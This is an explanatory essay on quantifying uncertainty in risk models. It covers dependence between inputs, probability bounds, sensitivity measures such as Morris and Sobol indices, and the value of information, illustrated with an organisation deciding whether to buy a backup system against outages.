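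The figure for the universe depends much more on the range chosen for the disputed fraction, the share of habitable planets on which life starts. If life started on all of them and every other factor were at the bottom of its range, the Galaxy would have 0.00001 civilisations. The observable universe has about 67 billion times as many stars, so it would have about 670,000. If life started on just 1% of habitable planets, there would still be at least 6,700. A run can leave humanity alone in the universe only if it draws a fraction below one in 670,000, and such draws are common only because the range is so wide.

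Life's early appearance on Earth may help narrow the input distribution for how easily life starts. An early start suggests that life starts easily, but the evidence is weakened by a selection effect. Evolution may need around four billion years to produce intelligent observers, and Earth's biosphere may last only five or six billion, so observers would find that life began early on their planet even if early starts were rare. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) accounts for this and puts the odds at 13 to 1 in favour of a quick start, using a date of 4.2 billion years ago for the last common ancestor of all living things. The odds fall to 3 to 1 if the calculation uses the 3.7-billion-year-old microfossils instead. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over which formula such calculations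 should use.

Baak and Snoek count humanity's existence as evidence. If the universe should contain n civilisations on average, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which drops to 5% when n is 0.051. They discard every run with a smaller n, much as the rule of three discards high values of p after a record with no events. This lowers the chance that the expected number is below one from 26% to 2.4% for the universe and from 48% to 32% for the Galaxy. The physicist Brandon Carter had argued in 1983 that humanity's existence is no evidence here, since people can only find themselves on a planet where life started. Baak and Snoek reply that evidence should count as it would have before anyone knew the outcome, and they compare humanity's existence to a coin landing heads many times in a row. The comparison does not settle the matter, because someone would still have been there to see the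 coin land tails.

An actual observation would change the estimate more than any of these arguments. Lumina calculated that finding microbes on Saturn's moon Titan would lower the chance of an otherwise empty Galaxy from 48% to 6.6% in its main rebuild. With an alternative version of the origin-of-life range, also from the 2018 paper, the chance would fall from 84% to 6.6%.

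## What does the simulation assume that nobody has measured?

Experts or records usually supply a range for one input at a time. A simulation also needs a probability for every value in that range and a rule for how the inputs vary together, and often nobody has evidence for either. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) sets out ten short, routine-looking problems of this kind. An ordinary simulation gets them wrong, or answers them only because the analyst has added assumptions that the problem does not contain.

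### Two ranges and nothing else

In the simplest problem, input A lies between 0.2 and 0.4, input B between 0.3 and 0.5, and the analyst knows nothing else about them. Their product must then lie between 0.06 (0.2 × 0.3) and 0.20 (0.4 × 0.5). Ferson put the problem to a mailing list of risk analysts, and about two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave that range. Nearly a third wanted a probability distribution, and most of them suggested drawing A and B from uniform distributions.

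Drawing the inputs uniformly adds information that nobody has measured. If the draws are also independent, 30% of the products land in the middle fifth of the range and only 5% in the top fifth, because a product near 0.20 needs both inputs to be high at once. But A might always be 0.4 and B always 0.5, which would make every product 0.20. An engineer who needs the product to stay out of the top fifth might be reassured by the 5%, although nothing in the problem supports that figure.

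### Inputs that move together

Another of Ferson's problems gives the full distributions of two inputs, A and B, and the task is to find how often their product exceeds 14. A is lognormal with a median of 2 and a standard deviation that is 10% of its mean. B is lognormal with a median of 5 and a standard deviation that is 20% of its mean. A simulation gives 6.5% if it treats A and B as independent, as most simulation software does by default. But the problem doesn't specify whether high values of A tend to occur with high values of B. Without the independence assumption, the answer can be anything from 0 to 25%.

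The outage model also draws the number of outages and the hours per outage independently, although old, neglected equipment probably fails more often and takes longer to repair. Such a tendency is usually measured by correlation, which describes how closely paired values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of r between the logarithms of these two inputs adds 2r × 0.421 × 0.668 to the variance of the logarithm of the loss and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

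| Correlation between the logarithms | Expected loss | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $2.1 million | $3.5 million | 26% |
| −0.5 | $2.4 million | $5.7 million | 36% |
| 0 (independent) | $2.8 million | $7.8 million | 39% |
| 0.5 | $3.2 million | $10 million | 41% |
| 1 | $3.7 million | $12.6 million | 42% |

Positive dependence makes the backup system look better, mainly because the worst cases get worse. Negative dependence is also possible, since staff who deal with many outages may get quicker at fixing them. At any correlation below about −0.42, the expected loss is less than the system's price. The advice to buy therefore depends partly on the correlation, which the organisation never estimated.

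Assuming independence without noticing can also distort a calculation that works backwards from a total to one of its components. Suppose the organisation knows the distributions of its total downtime and of its number of outages, and wants the distribution of hours per outage. Downtime is high partly because outages are numerous, so the two cannot be independent, and it would be a mistake to divide independent draws of one by independent draws of the other. In the outage example, doing so would widen the 90% range for hours per outage from a factor of 3 either side of the median to a factor of 4.4. If the organisation has paired records, it can divide each period's downtime by the same period's outages. Otherwise, it has to look for a distribution that reproduces the known downtime when multiplied by the number of outages, a procedure called deconvolution. Ferson notes that planners face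 this problem when they calculate how thoroughly to clean up a polluted site.

### How to make correlated draws

The computer starts with two independent draws from the standard bell curve, z₁ and w. It uses z₁ for the number of outages and

z₂ = r z₁ + √(1 − r²) w

for the hours. The weights keep the variance of z₂ at 1, because r² + (1 − r²) = 1, and give it a correlation of r with z₁. In the third of the five sample runs, z₁ is 1.34 and w is 1.175. With r = 0.5, z₂ is 1.69, so the hours rise from 21.9 to 30.9 and the loss goes from $8.8 million to $12.4 million. In the fifth run, which had few outages, the hours fall from 10.3 to 6.4.

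The method also works for inputs that are not lognormal. The computer converts each z into the share of the area under the bell curve to its left, which gives two uniform numbers that are still dependent. It then takes the value at the matching percentile of each input's distribution.

The pattern linking the two uniform numbers is called a copula. It is a function C(u, v) that gives the probability that the first input falls below its percentile u and the second falls below its percentile v, with both percentiles written as fractions. C(u, v) equals uv when the inputs are independent, min(u, v) when they always rise and fall together, and max(u + v − 1, 0) when they always move in opposite directions. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution can be split into the separate distributions of the inputs and a copula, so an analyst can choose the copula separately from those distributions.

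A correlation does not determine the copula. The recipe above produces the normal copula, but other copulas can have the same correlation. For example, the computer could toss a coin before each run and make outages and hours fully dependent if it lands heads and independent if it lands tails. The correlation between the logarithms would still be 0.5, yet the chance that both inputs exceed their 95th percentiles would be 2.6%, compared with 1.2% under the normal copula. The 95th percentile of the loss is about $10 million either way, while the 99.9th percentile is $50 million with the coin toss and $42 million with the normal copula. The choice hardly matters to the buyer of a backup system, but it could matter a great deal to a bank that has to hold capital against a one-in-a-thousand-year loss.

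With three or more inputs, the correlations also have to be compatible with one another. If outages have a correlation of 0.8 with both hours and cost, the correlation between hours and cost must be at least 0.28. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) warns that early versions of @Risk, a commercial simulation program, did not check for this and would have produced nonsensical results from impossible correlations.

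Some analysts prefer to model the cause of the dependence. They might draw the equipment's age at random and let it influence both the number and length of outages. This explains more than a correlation does, but it requires more knowledge about outages, and the equipment's age may itself depend on something else, such as the maintenance budget.

### Zero correlation is not independence

Suppose outages last longest at sites that have very few, because the staff are out of practice, and at sites that have very many, because the equipment is worn out. The correlation between the number of outages and their length could then be zero, because a straight line fitted to the points would be flat. Knowing the number of outages would still help a lot in predicting their length.

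Ferson and colleagues calculated how much the dependence between inputs can change a result. They took two inputs, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. If the inputs are independent, the chance that their sum is below 14 is 12.5%. If the analyst knows only that the correlation is zero, the chance could be anything from 0 to about 40%. Specifying a correlation of 0.5 narrowed the possibilities slightly overall but hardly at all in the tails, which are usually what matters in a risk assessment.

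Two inputs can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. Analysts can easily miss this because under the normal copula, zero correlation means independence. If they enter a measured correlation of zero into standard software, they will get independent draws, even though the records may not show that the inputs are independent.

### Limits that hold for any dependence

In 1935 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet published limits on the probability of two events, E and F, that hold however the events are related:

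max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F))

max(P(E), P(F)) ≤ P(E or F) ≤ min(1, P(E) + P(F))

The upper limit in the first line holds because the two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit holds because P(E and F) equals P(E) + P(F) − P(E or F), and P(E or F) cannot exceed 1. The second line follows similarly.

In the outage example, there is a 5% chance of more than 8 outages and a 5% chance that their average length is more than 30 hours. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0 to 5%, so the independent figure could be too low by a factor of 20. The assumption makes much less difference to the chance of at least one event, which is 9.75% under independence and between 5% and 10% in general.

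The same inequalities explain the 25% in Ferson's problem. If two cutoffs have a product of 14, such as 2.324 for A and 6.024 for B, then the product of A and B can exceed 14 only when at least one of them exceeds its cutoff. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances, 6.7% and 17.6%, or 24% in total. Other cutoffs give a larger sum, so this is the tightest limit, and it is close to the 25% that Ferson read off a computed graph.

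Some dependence between A and B reaches the limit. Suppose the top 24% of A's values are paired with the top 24% of B's in reverse order, so that the highest A goes with the lowest B in the group. All of these products are at least 14. This order avoids pairing a very high A with a very high B, where a lower value would have been enough.

Analysts who don't know how the inputs depend on each other often rerun the simulation with correlations from −1 to 1. In this problem, with the normal copula, the chance of exceeding 14 would range from almost 0 to 13%. These runs would miss the 24% case, because that arrangement pairs high values with high values but reverses the order among them, and no single correlation can reproduce it.

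Varying the correlation does bound the expected loss. The mean of a product of two inputs is highest when they rise together and lowest when they move in opposite directions. So if the hourly cost is independent of outages and hours, the expected loss is between $2.1 million and $3.7 million, however outages and hours depend on each other.

### Probability bounds

Similarly, an analyst who has no support for a particular input distribution can instead set upper and lower limits on the input's cumulative distribution function. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues call this pair of limits a probability box (*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, 2003). If the analyst knows only the input's minimum and maximum, the box is a rectangle, because between those two values the function could take any path up from 0 to 1.

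Additional facts narrow the box. Suppose single outages last between 3 and 40 hours and average 12.5. What share of them could last at least 30 hours? The share q is as large as possible if those outages last exactly 30 hours and all the others last 3. The average then requires

30q + 3(1 − q) = 12.5

so q is 35%. The smallest possible share is zero, since every outage could last 12.5 hours. A PERT distribution with the same minimum, maximum and mean gives less than 1%, which is within the limits but close to the bottom.

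In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya derive boxes for several other combinations of facts. A known median is especially useful because it fixes a point through which the curve must pass. They also build boxes from records, using a standard statistical band. With five records, the 95% band extends 56 percentage points above and below the observed distribution, so a box based on the organisation's five logged outages would exclude very little.

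Calculating with boxes is simple when one input is a range. In another of Ferson's problems, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and B is the same lognormal as before, with a median of 5. If A is 0.2, the product is below 1 half the time. If A is 0.3, it is below 1 about 2% of the time. The probability that the product is below 1 is therefore between 2% and 50%, whereas a simulation with a uniform distribution for A gives 15%. The bounds are the same whatever the dependence between A and B, as is usually the case when one input is known only as a range.

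To multiply two boxes, the computer can cut each into 100 horizontal slices, each a range of values with a 1% probability. If the inputs are positive and independent, it multiplies every slice of one box by every slice of the other, low end by low end and high end by high end, which gives 10,000 ranges with a probability of 0.01% each. The sorted low ends and the sorted high ends trace the two limits on the result. If the dependence is unknown, the computer searches over pairs of cutoffs instead, as in the problem with 14. The final limits are certain to contain the true distribution of the result if the input boxes contain the true distributions of the inputs and the formula is right.

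Ferson's last problem is that the formula itself may be wrong. For example, the cost per hour might rise as an outage continues, so the loss would not be a simple product of three inputs. If the organisation can list the plausible formulas, it can calculate bounds under each and keep the widest limits. Some analysts would instead average the results, giving more weight to formulas with more evidence. Others consider it nonsensical to average theories that cannot both be true.

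### Two-level sampling

Two-level sampling, also called second-order or two-dimensional Monte Carlo, keeps ordinary distributions but separates lack of knowledge from variability. Suppose the organisation is 90% sure that its median outage length is within a factor of 3 of 10 hours. Suppose also that 90% of outages fall within a factor of 3 of the median, whatever it is. The organisation wants to know how many of its outages last more than a day.

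1. In the outer loop, the computer draws a value for the median.
2. In the inner loop, it keeps that median fixed, draws thousands of single outages around it, and records the share that last more than 24 hours.
3. It then goes back to the outer loop for a new median, and repeats this several hundred times.

If the median outage lasts 10 hours, 9.5% of outages last more than a day. The 90% range for the median runs from 3.3 to 30 hours, and the share of outages longer than a day is 0.2% at the low end and 63% at the high end. An ordinary simulation that draws a fresh median for each outage gives only the average share over all medians, which is 18%. It does not show that better records could move the figure close to zero or above one half.

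This takes a million runs with 500 outer draws and 2,000 inner draws for each, and the organisation still has to supply a distribution for the median. Its shape is hard to justify, as it was for the input. Ferson and colleagues consider the method cumbersome and hard to interpret, and prefer bounds. Some Bayesians object instead that the second level is unnecessary because the 18% already combines both kinds of uncertainty.

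### Can a distribution represent ignorance?

Bayesians treat every probability as a degree of belief. To them a uniform distribution for A, which maximum entropy also gives, means only that the analyst has no reason to favour one value over another. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They also found that a set of test problems about uncertain expert knowledge, written for a 2002 workshop, did not represent what experts can realistically provide. This criticism seems fair for the problem that gives only two ranges, since an expert who can name 0.2 and 0.4 as limits can usually also say whether 0.39 would be more surprising than 0.3.

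Bayesians can also point out that the organisation must either buy the backup system or do without it, and that bounds of $2.1 million and $3.7 million on the expected loss don't settle whether $2.5 million is a good price. If it compares average costs and declines to buy, it is acting as though the expected loss were below the price, so it might as well state the probabilities that lead to that conclusion. Some decision rules need no probabilities, but they require other assumptions.

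The statistician Peter Walley showed how someone could reasonably hold bounds on a probability instead of a single value. The lower probability of an event is the most a person would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens. The upper probability is the least they would accept to sell that bet. A cautious person may leave a gap between the two prices and refuse to trade within it. The organisation cannot refuse in the same way, because going without a backup system is already one of its two options.

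Ferson concedes that most probability theorists side with the Bayesians, but argues for bounds based on the purpose of a risk assessment. A public-health agency needs to know how often people will be harmed, and Ferson writes that mixing in an analyst's beliefs would produce "a formal calculation of suspicions, rather than true frequencies of adverse events." Ferson accepts beliefs in supplementary what-if analyses if the analyst labels them clearly.

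This argument is stronger for a regulator than for the buyer of a backup system. An organisation spending its own money can reasonably act on its own beliefs, but people who live near a polluted site have not agreed to rely on the analyst's beliefs. However, bounds often depend on judgement too. If they are calculated from ranges as narrow as those given by Alpert and Raiffa's students, they could easily exclude the true answer, even if the arithmetic is rigorous.

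### What bounds cost

Bounds can be too wide to help with a decision. At the best-guess cost of $50,000 an hour, the backup system pays for itself if total downtime exceeds 50 hours. If outages and hours are independent, the chance of that is 39%. With no assumption about how they are related, it is between 4% and 78%. Varying the correlation from −1 to 1 under the normal copula gives a much narrower range, 18% to 42%, but leaves out many possible patterns. Some of those patterns are too contrived for any engineer to believe, but the 4% to 78% bounds still include them.

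Qualitative knowledge can narrow the bounds a little. They become 19% and 65% if the organisation is confident that many outages and long outages coincide at least as often as they would under independence, whatever thresholds define "many" and "long". Ferson and colleagues recommend starting with no assumption about dependence and adding only what the evidence supports. Analysts usually start from independence instead and add a correlation if someone objects.

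The bounds are sometimes narrower, and they can show an engineer with limited time which dependence to investigate first. Ferson and colleagues reworked a textbook analysis of a pressurised air tank that could rupture while a pump fills it. If all component failures are independent, the chance of a rupture is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system operates. With no assumptions about dependence, it is between 3 and 14 in 100,000. Nearly all of the possible increase comes from the pressure switch failing together with the timer or another part that should cut the power. The chance of that combination is less than 2 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but it might be as high as 1 in 10,000 if a fire or a bad repair could disable both.

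## Which uncertain inputs matter most to the answer?

An organisation that wants a firmer estimate of its outage losses could search old logs for repair times, ask other companies how often their systems fail, or get its accountants to work out what an hour of downtime costs. It probably can't do all of this well. Sensitivity analysis can help it decide what to investigate first by showing how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of the result, or to the choice that the result supports.

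### One input at a time

The simplest method moves one input from the bottom of its range to the top while the others stay at their best guesses.

| Input | Range | Loss at the bottom | Loss at the top | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per outage | 3.3 to 30 | $0.67 million | $6.0 million | $5.3 million |
| Number of outages | 2 to 8 | $1.0 million | $4.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Cost per hour | $33,000 to $75,000 | $1.3 million | $3.0 million | $1.7 million |

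A tornado chart shows these differences as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. For three inputs it takes seven runs, one with all the best guesses and two for each input. All three bars here cross $2.5 million, so any one of the inputs could determine whether the backup system pays for itself.

Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* that a tornado chart can't show whether the result rises in a straight line or along a curve, because it has only two points per input. A spider chart plots more points, but it moves every input by the same percentages, which is rarely realistic. It would be useless for the outage model, because raising any of the three inputs by 50% raises the loss by 50%. The three lines would coincide, even though the organisation is much less sure of the hours than of the hourly cost.

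Moving one input at a time also misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Lengthening each outage from 10 to 30 hours adds $4.0 million to the loss with 4 outages and $8.0 million with 8. Someone who added up the separate increases from the table would expect a loss of $8.0 million with 8 outages of 30 hours each, but the model gives $12 million.

Changing one input at a time leaves more combinations untested as the number of inputs grows. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) illustrates this with a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs, each scaled to length 1. The one-at-a-time runs sit at the cube's centre and in the middle of its faces, so they never reach the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. All the runs lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills 52% of a cube with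 three dimensions but only 0.25% of one with ten. Leaving the other combinations untested is harmless if the inputs' effects simply add up, but the analyst has to change inputs together to find out whether they do.

### The Morris method

The statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap improvement in 1991. It still moves one input at a time, but from many different starting points:

1. Choose a few levels for each input, such as its 5th, 35th, 65th and 95th percentiles.
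2. Pick a level at random for each input and run the model.
3. Move one input by two levels, up or down, and run the model again. The change in the result, counted as if the move had been upwards, is the input's elementary effect.
4. Leave that input where it is and move another. Continue until every input has moved once.
5. Start again from a new random point, usually five to fifteen times.

The formal definition divides each effect by the size of the step. All the steps here are the same size, so the figures below leave this out. One path through the outage model might look like this:

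| Move | Outages | Hours | Cost per hour | Loss | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 7.7 | $55,000 | $0.85 million | |
| Hours up | 2.0 | 30 | $55,000 | $3.30 million | $2.45 million |
| Outages up | 4.7 | 30 | $55,000 | $7.76 million | $4.46 million |
| Cost down | 4.7 | 30 | $33,000 | $4.70 million | $3.06 million |

On this path the hours seem to matter least because they changed first, when there were only two outages to multiply them by. Averaging over many paths corrects this. The usual measure, μ*, is the average size of an input's effects, ignoring sign so that increases and decreases don't cancel. With enough paths, μ* is $3.8 million for the hours, $2.6 million for the number of outages and $1.6 million for the hourly cost.

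The analyst also calculates σ, the standard deviation of each input's effects. If σ is much smaller than μ*, the input has about the same effect from every starting point, which suggests a linear relationship with no interactions (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014, *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*). In the outage model, σ is $2.8 million, $2.3 million and $1.6 million, nearly as large as μ* for every input, so the effects depend heavily on the starting point. With this method, the analyst can't tell whether interactions or a curved relationship is responsible.

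Iooss and Lemaître tried the Morris method on a model of a river that may overflow a dyke. The model had eight inputs, and they ran it 45 times, in five paths of nine runs each. The length of the river stretch, its width and its upstream level had no influence on either the height of the flood or the cost of the dyke, so the later analysis held them fixed. The method is mainly used to rule out inputs in this way. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes the method's results as only "semi-quantitative", good for finding inputs to ignore but not for dividing up the uncertainty among the rest.

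Models that take a long time to run, or that sometimes fail, are natural candidates for the Morris method. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applied it to a simulator of the human body with seven inputs, using 20 paths of 8 runs for each condition tested. It dropped an elementary effect whenever either of the two runs used to calculate it raised a warning. This keeps faulty runs out of the averages, but it could hide an input whose main effect is to make the simulator fail.

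### Sobol indices

Analysts who can afford more runs usually calculate Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. These divide the variance of the result among the inputs. The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when input i has a particular value and everything else varies. The numerator measures how much that average changes as the input changes. In the outage model, the mean number of outages times the mean hourly cost is about $225,000, so each extra hour of average outage length adds that much to the expected loss. Average outage length has a standard deviation of 9.37 hours, which gives the expected loss a standard deviation of $2.11 million. The standard deviation of the loss is $2.79 million, so the first-order index of average outage length is (2.11/2.79)², or 57%.

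The total index also counts the input's interactions:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except i. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the organisation knew everything but that one input.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per outage | 57% | 73% |
| Number of outages | 20% | 33% |
| Cost per hour | 6% | 12% |

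Interactions between inputs, mostly between the number of outages and their length, account for the 17% of the variance that the first-order indices leave unexplained. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every input involved in it. An input with a total index near zero can safely stay at a single value in later runs. The hourly cost should still vary because its total index is not near zero, even though its first-order index is low.

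The shares also depend on whether the loss is measured in dollars or on a logarithmic scale. For the logarithm of the loss, the three inputs' effects add up without interactions, and their shares are 65%, 26% and 9%. An analyst who cares about dollars should use the indices for dollars, but those indices give a lot of weight to the few runs with very large losses.

For most models there is no formula to work from, and the analyst has to estimate the indices. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, describe the standard scheme:

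1. Draw two separate sets of N runs, A and B.
2. For each input, make another set that copies A except for that input, whose values come from B.
3. Run the model on all the sets. With three inputs this takes 5N runs.
4. Compare each mixed set with A. Only one input differs, so half the average squared difference between the results, divided by the variance of the result, estimates that input's total index.
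5. Compare each mixed set with B, where only that input is the same. Multiply B's result by the mixed set's result minus A's result. The average of these products, divided by the variance, estimates the first-order index.

For example, take the first two of the five sample runs as one row of A and one row of B. The first run had 3.21 outages of 17.54 hours each and a loss of $2.90 million. Replacing the 17.54 hours with the second run's 5.00 hours lowers the loss to $0.83 million. Half the squared difference between the two losses is about 2.2, in squared millions of dollars. Over many such pairs the average would be 5.7, which is 73% of the variance of 7.8.

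Estimating the index of a single input to within 10% can take 10,000 model runs, according to Iooss and Lemaître. When each run is slow, analysts often fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and do the sampling on that instead. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) tested this at Los Alamos on a ten-input model of how metals deform. An emulator trained on 1,000 runs gave indices that matched those from two million runs of the model itself.

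### When inputs depend on each other

This division of the variance assumes that the inputs are independent. If the logarithms of outages and hours had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the formulas would still produce numbers, but those numbers could not be interpreted as shares of the variance.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per outage | 72% | 46% | 59% |
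| Number of outages | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Cost per hour | 4% | 10% | 7% |

The first-order indices now add up to 123%. Outages tend to be longer when there are more of them, so the first-order index for outage length includes some of the effect of the number of outages. The total index for length is lower than its first-order index because the number of outages already partly predicts their length. This can't happen when inputs are independent. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the result is the sum of two perfectly correlated inputs. Both total indices are zero, although the two inputs together fully determine the result.

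The last column shows Shapley effects, which use the economist Lloyd Shapley's rule for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. The analyst imagines learning the inputs' true values one at a time, credits each input with the additional variance it explains, and averages these credits over every possible order. The effects are never negative and add up to 100%.

Cho and Joseph object that Shapley effects can assign a share to an input the model doesn't use. For example, if the result equals one input, and a second, unused input has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, the unused input gets a Shapley effect of 41%. They prefer a different sharing rule that gives the unused input zero, and they extend that rule to noisy data.

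Whether zero is the better share for an input outside the formula depends on the analyst's goal. The number of calls to the organisation's help desk isn't in the outage formula, but it may rise and fall with the length of outages, so it could be useful to someone looking for a cheap source of information. Giving the calls a large share would mislead someone trying to reduce losses, because preventing the calls would not shorten any outages.

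### Keeping the inputs beside the results

An analyst who has saved the inputs of every run can sort the runs into groups to see whether increasing an input raises or lowers the result and where its influence is strongest, which an index doesn't show. The table below gives the average loss in each group when the outage model's runs are split at the medians of 4 outages and 10 hours.

| | Shorter outages | Longer outages |
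|---|---|---|
| Fewer outages | $0.96 million | $2.8 million |
| More outages | $1.9 million | $5.6 million |

Longer outages add $1.9 million to the average loss when outages are few and $3.7 million when they are many, which shows that the length and number of outages interact. The average loss exceeds the price of the backup system only in the two groups with longer outages.

SimDec, short for simulation decomposition, automates this. It calculates sensitivity indices from the saved runs and picks the most influential inputs. It then divides the range of each of these inputs into parts, such as low, medium and high, and colours the histogram of results by the combination each run belongs to.

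Timonen and colleagues used SimDec on both of their proposals for the Finnish health centres. The worse of the two, an automatic text message warning patients that a nurse was about to ring back so that fewer would miss the call, lost money in more than half of the runs. Two inputs, the saving per avoided missed call and the share of missed calls avoided, had sensitivity indices of 38% and 36%. SimDec divided each input into three parts, giving nine combinations. Only the combination with both inputs high made money on average, about €95,000, and individual runs within it ranged from a loss of €218,000 to a gain of €499,000.

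That is more useful to a manager than two percentages, because it shows that improving only one input would not be enough. But SimDec doesn't show whether the health centres can raise either input into its high range.

### What analysts do in practice

Most published work uses only the simplest of these methods. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed real options studies, which value a manager's freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. They searched for journal articles that mentioned both real options and sensitivity analysis and found 193. They excluded 49 because they could not get the full text and 13 because they were off topic, leaving 131.

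Kozlova and Yeomans classed 94% of the papers they reviewed as local. Of all the papers, 66% varied one input at a time and 22% varied two. Only four used a global method, which varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges and measures how much each contributes to the result. Two-thirds of the papers tested two to five inputs, and 6% tested more than ten.

Both of them have worked on SimDec and recommend it, so they have some interest in finding fault with the usual practice. Still, the counts are hard to dispute, and the search probably makes the field look better than it is, because most papers on real options don't mention sensitivity analysis in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The omission matters because the field's models routinely multiply a price by a quantity, which creates the same kind of interaction as in the outage model.

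### Influence on the decision

An input can have a large effect on the result without changing which option is best. To find the inputs that matter for a decision, analysts calculate the value of information, which is how much the expected result would improve if the decision-maker could resolve an uncertainty before choosing.

Based on its current estimates, the organisation buys the backup system for $2.5 million. If it knew the loss in advance, it would buy only when the loss would exceed that price. In the other 61% of cases, it would save an average of $1.16 million by not buying, so perfect information is worth about $0.70 million.

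Learning only the hours would be worth somewhat less. The expected loss is $225,000 times the hours, which exceeds $2.5 million when outages average more than 11.1 hours. There is a 56% chance that the true figure is lower. In that case the organisation would keep its money and be better off by an average of $0.97 million, so knowing the hours is worth 0.56 × 0.97, or about $0.55 million. The general formula, in the notation of Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, is

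Vᵢ = E[max over a of E[u(X, a) | Xᵢ]] − max over a of E[u(X, a)]

where a is the action, here to buy or not, and u is how good the outcome is, here the money spent or lost with a minus sign in front. The first term is the expected outcome of choosing after learning input i, and the second is the expected outcome of choosing now.

| What the organisation learns | Value if the system costs $2.5 million | Value if it costs $5 million |
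|---|---|---|
| Hours per outage | $0.55 million | $0.26 million |
| Number of outages | $0.30 million | $0.06 million |
| Cost per hour | $0.13 million | $0.003 million |
| All three | $0.70 million | $0.43 million |

At a price of $2.5 million, the inputs rank in the same order by the value of learning them as by their Sobol indices, but the gaps are smaller. The hourly cost has a first-order index of only 6%, yet learning it is worth almost a fifth as much as learning everything, because the expected loss is so close to the price that even a small correction can change the choice. At $5 million, the organisation would not buy the system, and hardly any plausible hourly cost would change that decision, so learning the hourly cost is worth almost nothing. The Sobol indices are the same at both prices because the price of the system does not affect the loss.

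The separate values in the second column add up to $0.98 million, more than the value of learning all three inputs together. Learning any one of them may be enough to prevent the same bad purchase, so the sum counts the same avoided loss more than once.

An analyst can estimate these values from runs already made. Straub and colleagues recommend plotting the results against one input and fitting a smooth curve. The analyst then uses the curve to choose the better action for each run, and averages the improvement over always taking the original action. With more than two actions, the analyst fits a curve for each.

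These values are upper limits on what a study could be worth, because a real study leaves some doubt. If a survey of similar organisations halved the variance of the logarithm of the hours, it would be worth about $0.35 million instead of $0.55 million. Studies also can't remove the uncertainty that comes from chance. Even if the organisation knew that it should expect 4.4 outages in five years, and outages occurred independently, the number would still have a standard deviation of about 2.1, compared with 1.9 for the input distribution. So most of the $0.30 million for learning the number of outages may be unobtainable, since no record can be used to determine how many will happen. Straub and colleagues therefore suggest comparing each value with that of a perfect model, which would remove all uncertainty due to lack of knowledge but leave the variability.

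The first of two real cases is a proposed basin in Bavaria to hold floodwater from the Danube. With future benefits discounted at 2% a year, the basin has an expected net benefit of €6.8 million, and learning the ratio of indirect to direct flood damage would be worth €215,000. At 1%, the expected net benefit rises to €27.7 million and learning the ratio is worth almost nothing, although the ratio's Sobol index stays the same.

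The other case is the choice between three Swiss sites for burying nuclear waste. One of thirteen criteria was erosion, which the analysts measured as the probability that the repository would be exposed within a million years. The rate of rock uplift had a large Sobol index at every site, so a geologist guided by the indices would have studied it further. But Nördlich Lägern had the lowest probability of exposure at every rate, so learning the rate could not have changed the choice and had an information value of zero. The information value of all the uncertain inputs together was also zero.

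Straub and colleagues conclude that the model was informative enough and that more data on its inputs would not change the decision. That conclusion is only as reliable as the model and the experts' input ranges. It also considers only erosion, though Nagra, the Swiss body responsible for the waste, picked the same site after weighing all the criteria.

Sobol indices measure influence on a decision in one special case. If the organisation has to choose a number, such as the size of a reserve fund, and the loss from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error, an input's first-order index equals its information value as a share of the value of knowing every input. Few real losses are that symmetrical. For example, a reserve that is too small usually does more harm than one that is too large.

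### The ranges decide the ranking

All of these measures depend on the input distributions, which may be little more than guesses. Suppose an overconfident engineer had given the hours a factor of 1.5 either side of the median instead of 3. The bar for the hours on the tornado chart would shrink from $5.3 million to $1.7 million. Their first-order index would drop from 57% to 18%, level with the hourly cost, and the index for the number of outages would rise to 56%. The expected loss would fall to $2.3 million, so the organisation would no longer buy the backup system, and the value of learning the hours would be only $0.16 million. The organisation would then spend its research budget on the number of outages and fail to correct the engineer's mistake.

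An input that the analyst enters as a single number has an index of exactly zero, however little anyone knows about it.

The Finnish study illustrates a milder form of the problem. In the proposal for clearer instructions, three inputs each accounted for about a third of the variance. The analysts had given two of these inputs a standard range of 30% up and down, and the third a range from 20% below to 40% above, so each range was 60 percentage points wide. Because the inputs are multiplied together, ranges of equal width made equal shares almost certain. The indices mostly reflect the assumption that the three inputs were equally uncertain.

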